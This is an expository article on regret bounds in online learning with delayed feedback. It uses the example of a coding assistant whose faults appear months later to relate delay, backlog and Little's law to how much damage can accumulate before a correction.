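# Regret bounds with delayed feedback, and AI actions whose harm shows late

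## Online learning, regret and the cost of learning from mistakes

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory about algorithms that make one decision after another and adjust as they see how each turned out. "Online" refers to this order of events, not to the internet. In the more familiar statistical approach, developers train a model on a fixed body of data and then test it on fresh data. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes these two phases as interleaved, because the algorithm must predict before it can update. Its mistakes while learning therefore count, and the field's central results are limits on their total. The theory grew out of statistics and game theory in the 1950s, and its applications now include ad selection, network routing and spam filtering.

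Suppose a coding assistant makes 1,000 changes a day to a company's software. A few contain a fault that nobody notices for three months, such as a slow corruption of stored records. By the time someone notices the first fault, the assistant has made roughly 90,000 more changes and may have repeated the error in many of them. What can a theory of learning from mistakes guarantee about such a system?

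An online learner cannot guarantee a small number of mistakes. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) considers a learner that must repeatedly choose between two actions, one right and one wrong. If a fair coin flip decides the right action each time, every algorithm errs half the time on average. A useful guarantee therefore has to be that the learner will do nearly as well as some reference policy would have done on the same decisions.

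### Rounds, losses and the comparator

The online learning protocol runs for T rounds. In each round t:

1. The learner chooses a decision xₜ from a set of allowed decisions.
2. It pays a loss ℓₜ(xₜ), a number that measures how badly the decision turned out.
3. It receives some feedback about ℓₜ and moves on to round t + 1.

The comparator, written u, is the policy against which the learner's record is measured. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the comparator's total loss over the same rounds:

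Regret(u) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

Without further qualification, u means the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy whose total loss over all T rounds turned out lowest.

Suppose each change the coding assistant makes has a loss of 1 if it contains a fault and 0 otherwise. If the assistant makes 30 faulty changes out of 1,000 in a day, and the best fixed policy (perhaps "always write a test before touching the database code") would have made 20, its regret is 10, or 0.01 per change. If the assistant had made 210 faulty changes and the best fixed policy 200, the regret would be the same. An assistant can therefore have low regret and still do a great deal of harm if every policy in the comparison is bad.

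A bound on the regret holds even if nobody knows u or the value of the regret. The statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the quantity in 1951, disliked the name "regret" partly for this reason. Orabona quotes Savage's worry that the name might suggest "that the loss necessarily becomes known", a concern that applies to faults that stay hidden for months.

Researchers want algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T. Dividing the regret by T gives the average excess loss per decision. If the regret is at most √T, that average is at most 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 decisions and 0.001 after a million. If the regret instead grows in proportion to T, say as 0.01 × T, the average stays at 0.01 however many decisions the learner makes. The field calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T. The term is a little misleading, because the total regret can still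 grow without limit, as √T does, even though the average goes to zero.

These regret bounds require losses of limited size. Hazan explains that if losses could be arbitrarily large, an opponent could make the first one enormous and shrink every later one, so the learner would never make up for its opening mistake. An assistant that can delete a company's only copy of its data faces a similar problem, and the low-stakes argument in AI alignment excludes such cases by assumption.

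### What the learner sees, and where the losses come from

The two main kinds of feedback are full information, where the learner finds out the loss every option would have caused, and bandit feedback, where it finds out only the loss from the option it took. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays.) Cesa-Bianchi's example is a program that sorts items under ten labels. It has full information if it is told the correct label after each guess, and bandit feedback if it is told only whether its guess was right.

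The coding assistant could receive either kind of feedback. If it drafts ten patches for one bug and the company runs all ten through the same tests, the results are full information. Once the company puts one patch into the product, it can observe only how that patch performs there. Faults that take three months to show will nearly always come as bandit feedback, since no company runs the nine rejected patches in production for that long. Commercial systems already learn from roughly this kind of feedback. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has an autocompletion model that handles over 400 million requests a day. It trains the model on whether users accept or reject suggestions, and users respond only to the suggestions they are shown.

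Losses can also be either i.i.d. or adversarial. I.i.d. losses (the stochastic case) are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Adversarial losses may follow any sequence, so a guarantee must hold in the worst case. Orabona illustrates the difference with a game in which, each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared error. In the i.i.d. version, the numbers come from one distribution, and a learner who knew that distribution would do best on average by guessing its mean every time. In the adversarial version, the opponent may pick each number to hurt the learner, even after seeing the guess.

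One simple strategy, guessing the average of all past numbers, handles both. Its regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence, which is under 60 after a million rounds. The strategy works because the best guess in hindsight can change only slightly from one round to the next, so the learner's guess stays close to it.

Choosing whatever worked best so far can fail for other kinds of loss. Suppose the learner picks a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number multiplied by 0.5 in the first round, then by −1 and 1 alternately. From the second round on, the number that would have done best so far is always the worst choice for the current round, so the learner loses 1 each time. Someone who always plays 0 loses nothing. The learner's regret is therefore close to T, the worst possible order of growth.

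A deployed AI system is neither an i.i.d. source nor a malicious opponent. The i.i.d. assumption fails because users, tasks and the model all change. Anthropic (2026) studied how use of its Claude models changed between November 2025 and February 2026, a period in which it also released two new versions of Opus. According to PPC Land's report on the study, personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Some models change even faster. Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. A fault that takes three months to appear would come from a model several versions old, used by a different mix of people.

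Adversarial bounds still hold under this drift because they apply to any sequence of losses. But they are pessimistic, because most users are not trying to make the assistant fail. The simplest adversarial results also assume that losses do not depend on the learner's earlier actions, whereas a coding assistant changes the codebase it will work on later. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that this dependence makes the meaning of regret ambiguous. A comparator that had acted differently from the start would have faced different losses, so regret computed on the learner's sequence does not measure the difference that following the comparator would have made.

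### The square-root bounds

Martin Zinkevich introduced online gradient descent, the standard algorithm for a wide class of problems with convex losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it is shaped like a bowl, possibly with flat stretches. A differentiable convex function also never falls below any of its tangents, and the proof of the algorithm's regret bound depends on this property.

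The decision is like the setting of one or more dials, such as how readily the assistant asks for human review. After each round, the learner computes the gradient gₜ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at its current setting. It moves in the opposite direction with step size η, and if that leads outside the allowed set, it moves to the nearest allowed point. Let W be the width of the allowed set (the largest distance between two settings in it) and G the steepest slope any loss can have. The proof has four steps.

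1. By convexity, the excess loss in round t is at most gₜ · (xₜ − u).
2. Moving to the nearest allowed point never increases the distance to u. Expanding the square of that distance gives ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ · (xₜ − u) + η²G².
3. Rearranging, the excess loss in round t is at most (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.
4. In the sum over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves regret of at most W²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

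Choosing η = W/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes W·G·√T. The bound holds because when the learner does much worse than u in a round, its correction brings it closer to u, and the total amount by which it can come closer is limited. If T is not known in advance, Hazan shows that shrinking the steps over time makes the bound only 1.5 times as large.

No algorithm can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case, even with i.i.d. losses. Hazan's argument uses coin tosses again. If each loss is random with mean zero, every learner's expected total loss is zero, while the best fixed decision in hindsight benefits from the chance imbalance between heads and tails, which is of order √T. Part of the regret therefore arises because the comparison decision is chosen after the losses are known.

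With bandit feedback and K separate options, the learner has to use some decisions to find out how good the options are. The Exp3 algorithm keeps a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to draw one at random. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of the option it drew, so the loss of an option with a one-in-ten chance counts tenfold when that option is drawn. These estimates are correct on average, and Exp3 shifts probability away from options with high total estimated losses. For losses between 0 and 1 that are fixed in advance, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K). A refined method achieves order √(KT), which is the best possible.

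The lower bound on regret, √(KT)/20, arises because data is scarce. With K options and T decisions, at least one option gets no more than T/K trials, too few to tell a success rate of one half from a rate better by √(K/T). With ten options and 90,000 decisions, that gap is about one percentage point. A learner that never finds the better option has a regret of T × √(K/T) = √(KT). When the losses are i.i.d. and the gap between options stays fixed as T grows, regret measured against the option that is best on average can be much smaller, of order ln T.

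The table applies both upper bounds to the assistant's 1,000 changes a day, with W·G set to 1 and K to 10.

| Decisions | Gradient descent: total regret | Per decision | Exp3: total regret | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one day) | 32 | 0.032 | 215 | 0.21 |
| 90,000 (three months) | 300 | 0.0033 | 2,036 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 (under three years) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 6,786 | 0.0068 |

Current AI systems run on neural networks, whose loss is not a convex function of their weights. The gradient descent bound therefore does not cover the training of a language model. Swapping two of a trained network's internal units, together with their connections, leaves its output and its loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, the weights halfway between the original and swapped weights would have to do at least as well. But at that halfway point the two units are identical, so the network has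 in effect lost one of them, which usually makes it worse.

The bandit bound is less demanding because it treats each option as a black box. The ten options could be ten complete neural networks, or ten sets of instructions for one network. The bound covers the choice among them, so the comparator is only the best of those ten.

Both algorithms use the loss from round t to make the decision in round t + 1. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, treat this as the special case of zero delay and warn that results proved for it do not apply when feedback is late. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, observe that late feedback is common in practice. For example, a recommendation system has to serve new users before it receives data on what earlier users clicked. Composer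 comes fairly close to zero delay, since Cursor reports that user feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. But a user who keeps an edit today cannot report a fault that will not appear for three months.

The figure of 0.023 in the table's middle row assumes 90,000 observed losses. With faults of that kind, the company in the example would have observed none after 90,000 decisions. Every bound above assumes that the learner sees each loss before it makes the next decision, and that assumption fails here.

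## From an action to its correction: latency and backlog

When someone complains that feedback on a faulty change came "three months late", several different dates may be meant. For a harmful action by an AI system, there are six to keep apart:

1. The system acts, for example by writing a change to a company's code.
2. The harm occurs.
3. Someone notices the harm.
4. Someone traces it to the action.
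5. The developers start running a changed model that no longer makes the mistake.
6. The people who use the system's earlier outputs repair them.

Evidence latency is the calendar time from the action to the tracing. Retraining latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes between the tracing and the changed model, if the tracing yields usable data. The dates can come in a different order. A reviewer may find a security hole before any attacker uses it, and an engineer may repair corrupted records without learning what corrupted them.

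Online learning theory has no counterpart to the repair date. The learner improves its next decision, but earlier losses stay in the total unchanged. In software, most of the remaining work can come after the model is changed, when earlier actions still have to be repaired.

### What a changed model leaves in place

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced a short piece of code for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers. The code sends visitors files from a public folder by adding the path they request to the folder's own path. It doesn't check for double dots, which mean "go up one folder", so a visitor who types enough of them can read files on the server outside the public folder.

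The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010, on a GitHub page for sharing snippets. A developer warned there in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another repeated the warning in 2014, and a third tested the code and declared it safe. The researchers think such tests misled people because web browsers and the command-line tool curl remove the double dots before sending a request, so an ordinary test never triggers the flaw. A version appeared in a Mozilla community document in 2015, and someone fixed it in 2022. The version on Stack Overflow, on a question page with more than 758,000 views, was still vulnerable when the researchers wrote their paper.

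Fixing the Mozilla page protected anyone who copied from it afterwards but left existing copies unchanged. Akhoundali and colleagues scanned GitHub, ran the suspect projects in isolation and successfully attacked 1,756 of them. They sent 464 reports with full details of the flaw and a patch, and 63 (14%) led to a fix. Many of the other projects no longer had a maintainer.

Chatbots of the time had learned the same code. They wrote an exploitable server in 76 of 80 responses to requests for a simple file server, and in 56 of 80 when the request specified a secure one. If a developer had retrained one of these chatbots to avoid the flaw, the next server it wrote would have been safe, but every server it had already written would have stayed vulnerable until its owner changed the code.

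Copying code makes repair slower because it usually leaves no record of where the code came from. A package manager lists each outside component a project uses and its version, so automated tools can propose an update when a fix appears. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, found that only 4.3% of copies documented their origin. In one case, code that the PointCloudLibrary project had copied from the compression library zlib missed zlib's fix for a flaw and stayed vulnerable for nearly nine years. Even a prompt repair can spread slowly. The mapping library gdal adopted one outside fix in 3 days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on gdal.

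*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) examines a flaw in another compression library, LZ4, and lists 36,284 projects with the vulnerable file and 12,042 with the fixed one. Another 7,443 had edited the file, so their status was unknown. Many of the vulnerable projects were old, abandoned copies of the whole library, so the count overstates how much software in use was at risk.

Researchers have only recently begun tracing flaws to AI systems. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the researcher Hanqing Zhao says that nobody was tracking vulnerabilities from AI-written code before his laboratory launched its Vibe Security Radar, which has scanned over 43,000 security advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the project counted 6 such vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in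 March. These counts do not show when an AI system wrote the code, which one would need to know to calculate evidence latency.

### Seeing a loss late and suffering it late

Suppose the coding assistant's change starts corrupting records on the day it goes live, and a customer notices ninety days later. The company suffers the loss from the first day but doesn't learn of it until day ninety. If the change instead opens a security hole that an attacker first uses on day ninety, the loss itself doesn't begin until then.

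Standard delayed-feedback theory covers late observation. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) uses a protocol in which the learner incurs the loss from decision t in round t but receives feedback on it only dₜ rounds later. The loss depends on that one decision.

Some late harm fits this protocol. If the eventual harm from the security hole depends only on the change that opened it, one can count all of that harm on the day of the change and treat the attack as a late report. This method ignores a practical difference between the two cases, since a company that finds the hole on day sixty can still close it and avoid the attack, but a company that finds corruption on day sixty is too late to prevent the first sixty days of it.

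The bookkeeping fails when the harm from an action also depends on other decisions, for instance if the assistant later builds a payment system on top of the faulty change. Tang, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, study problems of this type, such as a bank whose past approvals affect how well people in a social group can repay loans later. The learner in their model sees each reward immediately, but standard bandit algorithms that ignore the effect of past actions still have regret that grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm repeats an action until its effects settle and only then evaluates it. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) for a fixed number of options, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm has a better order in T.

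Their result depends on old actions gradually losing influence. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove that some such limit is needed for a useful guarantee on "policy regret", which compares the learner's loss with what the comparator would have lost had it been acting from the start. If losses can depend on the entire past, no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. For example, the first action could fix every later loss. If losses depend only on a bounded number of recent actions, any standard bandit algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T can be converted into one whose policy regret does too.

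Delay theory also applies to late consequences that end within a known window, provided the learner can work out how much each decision contributed to them. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) considers convex losses that depend on the current decision and the m before it. For each decision, the paper adds up its contributions to all the losses it influences. The learner can complete that sum only m rounds later, so the decision can be treated as one whose feedback is delayed by m rounds. Working out these contributions would be hard for a company with 90,000 interacting code changes.

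### Counting delays and backlogs

Real systems make decisions and receive reports at irregular moments. Ryabchenko and colleagues therefore place both on one continuous timeline in their paper on reducing delayed to immediate feedback. Each decision t has a waiting interval, which starts when the learner makes the decision, at time lₜ, and ends when its outcome arrives, at time rₜ. No two of these times coincide. The main quantities are then:

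- The delay dₜ is the number of further decisions the learner makes during the waiting interval of decision t.
- The backlog σₜ is the number of earlier decisions whose outcome is still unknown just before the learner makes decision t.
- The total delay D is the sum of all the delays.
- The maximum delay and maximum backlog are the largest values of dₜ and σₜ.

Delay in this sense is measured in decisions, so the same calendar time can mean very different delays. In ninety days, the coding assistant makes 90,000 further changes, while an adviser who makes one recommendation a week makes 12.

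Ryabchenko and colleagues give an example with five decisions. The outcome of decision 1 arrives only after decision 5, and the outcome of decision 2 arrives between decisions 4 and 5. The outcomes of decisions 3, 4 and 5 each arrive before any further decision.

| Decision | Delay | Earlier decisions still waiting | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
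| 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | | 6 |

The two sums are always equal because both count the pairs of decisions in which the learner made the later one before knowing the outcome of the earlier one. In the example, the pairs are (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,3) and (2,4). Counting the pairs by earlier decision gives the delays, and counting them by later decision gives the backlogs. Dividing both sums by the number of decisions shows that the average backlog equals the average delay.

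The maximum delay and the maximum backlog can differ greatly. Suppose that only the first of 90,000 decisions has a late outcome, which arrives after all the others. Its delay is 89,999, and so is the total delay. At every later decision only that outcome is missing, so the maximum backlog is 1. A small backlog therefore does not rule out a very late outcome, which might be the serious one.

A large backlog, however, always requires a large total delay. If m decisions are still waiting for their outcomes when the learner makes a new one, the most recent has a delay of at least 1, the next at least 2, and so on up to at least m for the oldest. Their delays add up to at least m(m + 1)/2, which is more than m²/2. The maximum backlog therefore can't exceed √(2D), where D is the total delay, and it can't exceed the maximum delay either. With a total delay of 89,999, at most 424 outcomes can be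 missing at once.

### From calendar time to backlog

A company is more likely to know its latency in days than its delay measured in decisions. Little's law, from queueing theory, connects the two. It is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the rate at which they arrive, and W the average time each one stays. (W is a waiting time here, not the width in the gradient descent bound.) The items here are decisions with unknown outcomes, so the average backlog equals the decision rate times the average latency.

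Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved the law for processes whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A deployed AI system rarely meets that condition. Fifty years later, Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gave a much shorter proof for a finite period, without the condition. Suppose a company observes N decisions over P days, with no outcome missing at the start or the end. Each decision contributes one "decision-day" for every day it waits. If A is the total number of decision-days, then:

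- the average backlog is L = A/P
- the decision rate is λ = N/P
- the average latency is W = A/N

Multiplying the last two gives λW = (N/P) × (A/N) = A/P = L. The proof works because a waiting decision adds to the backlog and to its own latency at the same time. Outcomes can arrive in any order, and the rate may vary during the period. But the equation is exact only for records of what has already happened. To forecast a backlog, the company has to assume something about future rates and latencies.

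At 1,000 decisions a day, a latency of one day gives a backlog of 1,000 decisions awaiting outcomes, and a latency of ninety days gives a backlog of 90,000. The larger backlog takes ninety days to build up, since no outcomes arrive before then. After that it stays level, because 1,000 outcomes arrive and 1,000 new decisions are made each day.

The assistant's rate is higher than at least one large company's, though not absurdly so. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company merges over 1,300 code changes a week that AI agents wrote entirely and humans reviewed. With a latency of ninety days, the backlog would be about 16,700 changes.

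Little's law also holds separately for each class of decision. Suppose 900 of the assistant's daily changes affect only the look of a page, and their outcome is clear within a day, while the other 100 affect the database and take ninety days to assess. The backlog is then 900 + 9,000 = 9,900 changes, and database changes make up 91% of it. This calculation helps only if the company can tell the classes apart in advance. If any change might have a fault that takes ninety days to appear, a first day without problems doesn't show that a change is safe, and all 1,000 daily changes stay in the backlog for ninety days.

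### Damage before the first correction

Let h be the most harm one decision can do. The assistant receives its first outcome on day ninety, after making 90,000 changes. Until then, it cannot learn to stop making a slow fault, so in the worst case every change in the backlog contains the fault and the total harm is 90,000h. If the company then needs a week to retrain the model, the assistant makes k = 7,000 more changes in that time, and the worst case grows to 97,000h.

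This limit is valid only if h covers all the harm that follows from a change until someone repairs it, including harm from copies. If a fault corrupts records every day, slower repair increases h.

The expected damage is usually much lower. If a fraction p of changes is faulty and each fault does the full harm h, the expected damage is p × h × backlog. The table uses h = $1,000 and p = 0.001, and leaves out retraining time.

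| Changes a day | Latency | Backlog | Worst case | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 90 days | 90,000 | $90 million | $90,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 10,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 90 days | 900,000 | $900 million | $900,000 |

The importance of the worst case depends on whether faults occur independently. If they do, the number of faults among 90,000 changes will usually be within about 20 of the expected 90, and a loss of $90 million is effectively impossible. But one model writes all the changes, and it may make the same mistake each time. If there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a flaw affecting every change, and there are otherwise no faults, the expected damage is again $90,000, but the actual damage is either zero or $90 million. Real systems fall between these two cases because a flaw usually affects only certain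 tasks.

If use grows tenfold and latency stays the same, the worst-case damage and the expected damage both grow tenfold. The fault rate per change stays constant, so a company that watches only this rate would see no warning. To keep damage at its earlier level, the company would have to cut latency from ninety days to nine.

Heavier use could shorten or lengthen latency. More users may run into a fault sooner, unless it takes a fixed time to appear, as with a fault in a yearly report. But a company has a limited number of engineers to trace faults, so ten times as many reports could leave each report waiting longer. This differs from the queue to which Joulani and colleagues liken the missing outcomes, which has infinitely many servers, so nobody waits for anyone else. If latency doubled to 180 days as use grew tenfold, the backlog would rise from 90,000 to 1.8 million.

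## What a fixed delay costs

The simplest delay to analyse is a fixed one, where the outcome of each decision arrives after exactly d further decisions. The learner makes its first d + 1 decisions before it sees any outcome. After that it receives one outcome per decision, as an undelayed learner does, but each outcome is d decisions old. How much regret this adds depends mainly on whether old outcomes are still informative about current decisions.

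### Copies that take turns

Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich solved the worst case for full information in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002). One application was computer memory, where a system can save time by fetching data before a program needs it, and so has to predict several steps ahead. Their method uses d + 1 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation.

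With a delay of 2, for example, there are three copies. Copy A makes decisions 1, 4, 7 and so on, copy B makes decisions 2, 5, 8, and copy C makes decisions 3, 6, 9. The outcome of decision 1 arrives just after decision 3, in time for copy A to use it in decision 4. Each copy has all of its own past outcomes before it decides again, so it runs as if there were no delay.

Suppose that the algorithm's regret without delay is at most f(n) after n decisions and that d + 1 divides T. The proof then has three steps.

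1. Each copy makes T/(d + 1) decisions without delay. Its regret against the best fixed policy for those decisions is at most f(T/(d + 1)).
2. The best fixed policy for all T decisions can't do better on one copy's decisions than the policy that is best for those decisions alone.
3. The total regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' regrets, which is (d + 1) × f(T/(d + 1)).

If f(n) = √n, the regret bound is √((d + 1)T), so the delay multiplies the bound by √(d + 1). This factor is about 32 for a delay of 1,000 decisions and 300 for a delay of 90,000.

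Delay multiplies regret by a larger factor in problems where regret is low without it. In the game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, guessing the average of past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 55 after 365,000 rounds. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the copies' bound is about 27,600, 500 times as large. For problems with logarithmic regret, Ryabchenko and colleagues give the best possible order as (d + 1) ln T, so a delay of d rounds multiplies the regret by about d.

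Having the copies take turns in a fixed order only works if the delay is constant and known in advance. Joulani and colleagues removed this requirement with an algorithm called BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback). BOLD gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for the outcome of its last one, and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. It ends up with one copy more than the maximum backlog, so for a constant delay it reduces to the method of Weinberger and Ordentlich. It also works with any base algorithm, including bandit algorithms. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some patterns of varying delay, every way of assigning decisions to copies leaves a logarithmic gap to the best possible bound, and presents a single learner that closes it.

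The copies look wasteful because they never share what they learn. With a ninety-day delay, the coding assistant would need 90,001 copies, each making about four decisions a year.

### Why no learner can do better in the worst case

For full information, the copies' bound is still the best possible up to a constant factor. The proof uses an adversary who keeps the losses the same for a block of d + 1 rounds and then chooses new ones. The outcome of the first decision in a block arrives only after the last decision in it, so the learner makes all d + 1 decisions without any information about that block. Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009) point out in *Slow Learners are Fast* that knowing about the blocks in advance wouldn't help the learner.

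Each block is in effect one round with losses d + 1 times as large, and there are T/(d + 1) blocks. If an adversary can force a regret of R(n) on every undelayed learner in n rounds, it can force a regret of (d + 1) × R(T/(d + 1)) on every delayed learner in T rounds. When R(n) is of order √n, this is again of order √((d + 1)T).

The coding assistant could face something like this without an adversary. Suppose there are two ways to write database code, and at the start of each ninety-day quarter a coin flip decides which one will make every change faulty that quarter. All faults take ninety days to appear, so the assistant has to choose blindly every quarter. Over four quarters, it can expect half of its 360,000 changes, or 180,000, to be faulty. The better method in hindsight fails in an average of 1.25 of the four quarters, producing 112,500 faulty changes. The expected regret is the difference,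 67,500. The copies' upper bound for the same problem is 180,000, less than three times as much.

If faults appeared after one day instead, the same sequence would be easy. The assistant could switch methods one day into each quarter if it had started with the wrong one. It would expect to make about 2,000 faulty changes in the year, far fewer than the best fixed method would. A sequence would be hard for a learner with a one-day delay only if the losses changed roughly every day. The difficulty therefore depends on how fast the losses change compared with the delay.

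### One learner with stale gradients

Langford and colleagues wanted to speed up learning by dividing it among several processor cores. If n cores take turns updating one shared set of parameters, each core's gradient is n − 1 updates old when the core applies it. Their algorithm is ordinary gradient descent with these stale gradients, each of which is the slope of an old loss at parameter values that have since changed.

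Proving the regret bound takes only one addition to the proof for gradient descent without delay. As before, W is the width of the allowed set, G is the steepest slope of any loss, and η is the step size.

1. When the gradient from round t arrives, the learner has taken up to d steps since that round.
2. Each step covers a distance of at most ηG, so the setting has moved by at most dηG.
3. Applying the gradient at the new setting instead of the old one adds at most G × dηG = dηG² to the bound on the excess loss in each round.
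4. Over all rounds, the regret is at most W²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 + dηG²T.

With the step size that was best without delay, W/(G√T), this bound is (d + 1) × W·G·√T. If the learner divides that step size by √(2d + 1), the bound falls to W·G·√((2d + 1)T), which is within a factor of √2 of the copies' bound. For 365,000 decisions, a delay of 1,000 and W·G = 1, the original step size gives a bound of about 605,000, which is more than the number of decisions. The smaller step size gives about 27,000.

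Large steps are dangerous because their effect shows only after the learner has taken many more. Similarly, someone using a shower with slow pipes may keep turning the tap while the water is cold, and then get scalded. Langford and colleagues warn that the parameters can swing back and forth in this way if the steps are too large. Smaller steps avoid this but make the learner slower to respond when conditions change.

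Ryabchenko and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. They split the regret into the regret of an undelayed learner that receives the outcomes in their order of arrival, and a term for how much the learner's decisions change while it waits for outcomes.

### When old outcomes are as good as new ones

When losses are i.i.d., an adversary can't arrange them in blocks. Every outcome comes from the same distribution, so one from ninety days ago is as informative as one from a minute ago. At decision t, the delayed learner has as much information as an undelayed learner has at decision t − d. This constant lag adds less and less regret as the learner's estimates settle.

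*Parallel Online Learning* (Hsu, Karampatziakis and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof for losses of 0 or 1. The learner always picks the policy with the fewest errors in the outcomes received so far. While it waits for the first outcomes, it loses at most 1 per decision, or d in total. Once it has n outcomes, its choice is worse than the best policy by an amount of order 1/√n, because averages of n independent outcomes are about that accurate. These amounts add up to order √T over T rounds, so the total regret is of order d + √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

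Joulani and colleagues' main finding is that delay multiplies the regret when losses are adversarial but only adds to it when they are i.i.d. They proved the i.i.d. result for bandit feedback too, using a method that keeps a separate queue of outcomes for each option. When the base algorithm chooses an option, the method returns a stored outcome from that option's queue or, if the queue is empty, keeps choosing the option until an outcome arrives. The base algorithm performs as it would without delay, because stored and fresh outcomes have the same distribution.

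The extra regret from waiting is at most the sum, over all options, of how much worse the option is than the best one times the largest number of its outcomes that are missing at once. Suppose the assistant has ten coding policies, and nine of them cause a fault in one more change per hundred than the best one does. With a delay of 90,000 changes, each inferior policy adds at most 0.01 × 90,000 = 900 faults, or 8,100 in all. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a newer algorithm whose bound uses an average over the options instead of the sum, which reduces the figure to about 810, leaving out constant factors.

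Stale gradients also do less harm when losses are i.i.d., provided the slopes change smoothly. Langford and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d² log T + √T here. Early on, the learner is far from the best setting and its gradients point roughly the same way, so late gradients make it overshoot. Later, its steps are so small that its setting barely moves during the delay.

### Bandit feedback

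Joulani and colleagues could not prove that their bounds were the best possible outside the full-information setting. The block argument fails for bandit feedback because a learner can try different options within a block of identical losses, and so may learn much more by the end of the block than it could from one decision.

In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) determined the best possible regret for adversarial losses, up to logarithmic factors. It is of order √((K + d)T), where K is the number of options. Alternating between d + 1 copies of the best bandit algorithm gives a larger regret, of order √((d + 1)KT), because the number of options is multiplied by d + 1 instead of added to d.

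They achieved it with a single copy of Exp3 that updates its probabilities whenever a loss arrives. If the learning rate is small enough, no option's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d in one round, so over d rounds it can grow by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. The probabilities therefore can't rise far above those the learner used when it made the decision, and the late loss is still a useful correction.

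For ten options, 365,000 decisions and a delay of 1,000, the copies' bound is about 60,400 and the better bound is about 19,200, leaving out constants and logarithms. With full information, the bound would be about 19,100. When the delay is much larger than the number of options, seeing only the chosen option's outcome adds almost nothing to the worst-case regret. The coding assistant's slow faults nearly always come as bandit feedback, so the missing information about rejected options is a minor problem for it compared with the delay.

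A company also doesn't have to know beforehand whether its losses will be adversarial or i.i.d. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) presents one algorithm for fixed delays whose regret is of the best possible order in the adversarial case and near-optimal in the i.i.d. case. The 2025 algorithm's regret matches the known lower bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors.

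### Between the two cases

*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (Shamir and Szlak, 2017) studies settings between adversarial and i.i.d. losses. An adversary chooses the sequence of losses, and the learner, before seeing any of them, may move each one by up to M places. With M = 0 the sequence stays adversarial, and with M = T the learner can shuffle all of it, which makes it almost i.i.d.

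Their algorithm divides the sequence into blocks of M rounds and shuffles each block at random. For the first d rounds of a block, the learner has no outcomes from that block, so delay increases regret as usual. In the remaining rounds, the outcomes that arrive come from the same shuffled block and are, on average, representative of the current losses. The longer the block, the smaller the share of decisions made in those first d rounds. When M is at least d, the regret is of order √(T(d²/M + 1)).

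For a year of the assistant's work with a delay of 1,000, this formula gives about 6,100 if the learner can shuffle 10,000 changes at a time, compared with 19,100 for the adversarial bound. But Shamir and Szlak prove that shuffling can't improve the order of the worst-case regret if M is at most d/3. The adversary can then use blocks of only d/3 rounds. Even after shuffling, the losses in a block stay so close together that the learner has dealt with all of them before the block's first outcome arrives.

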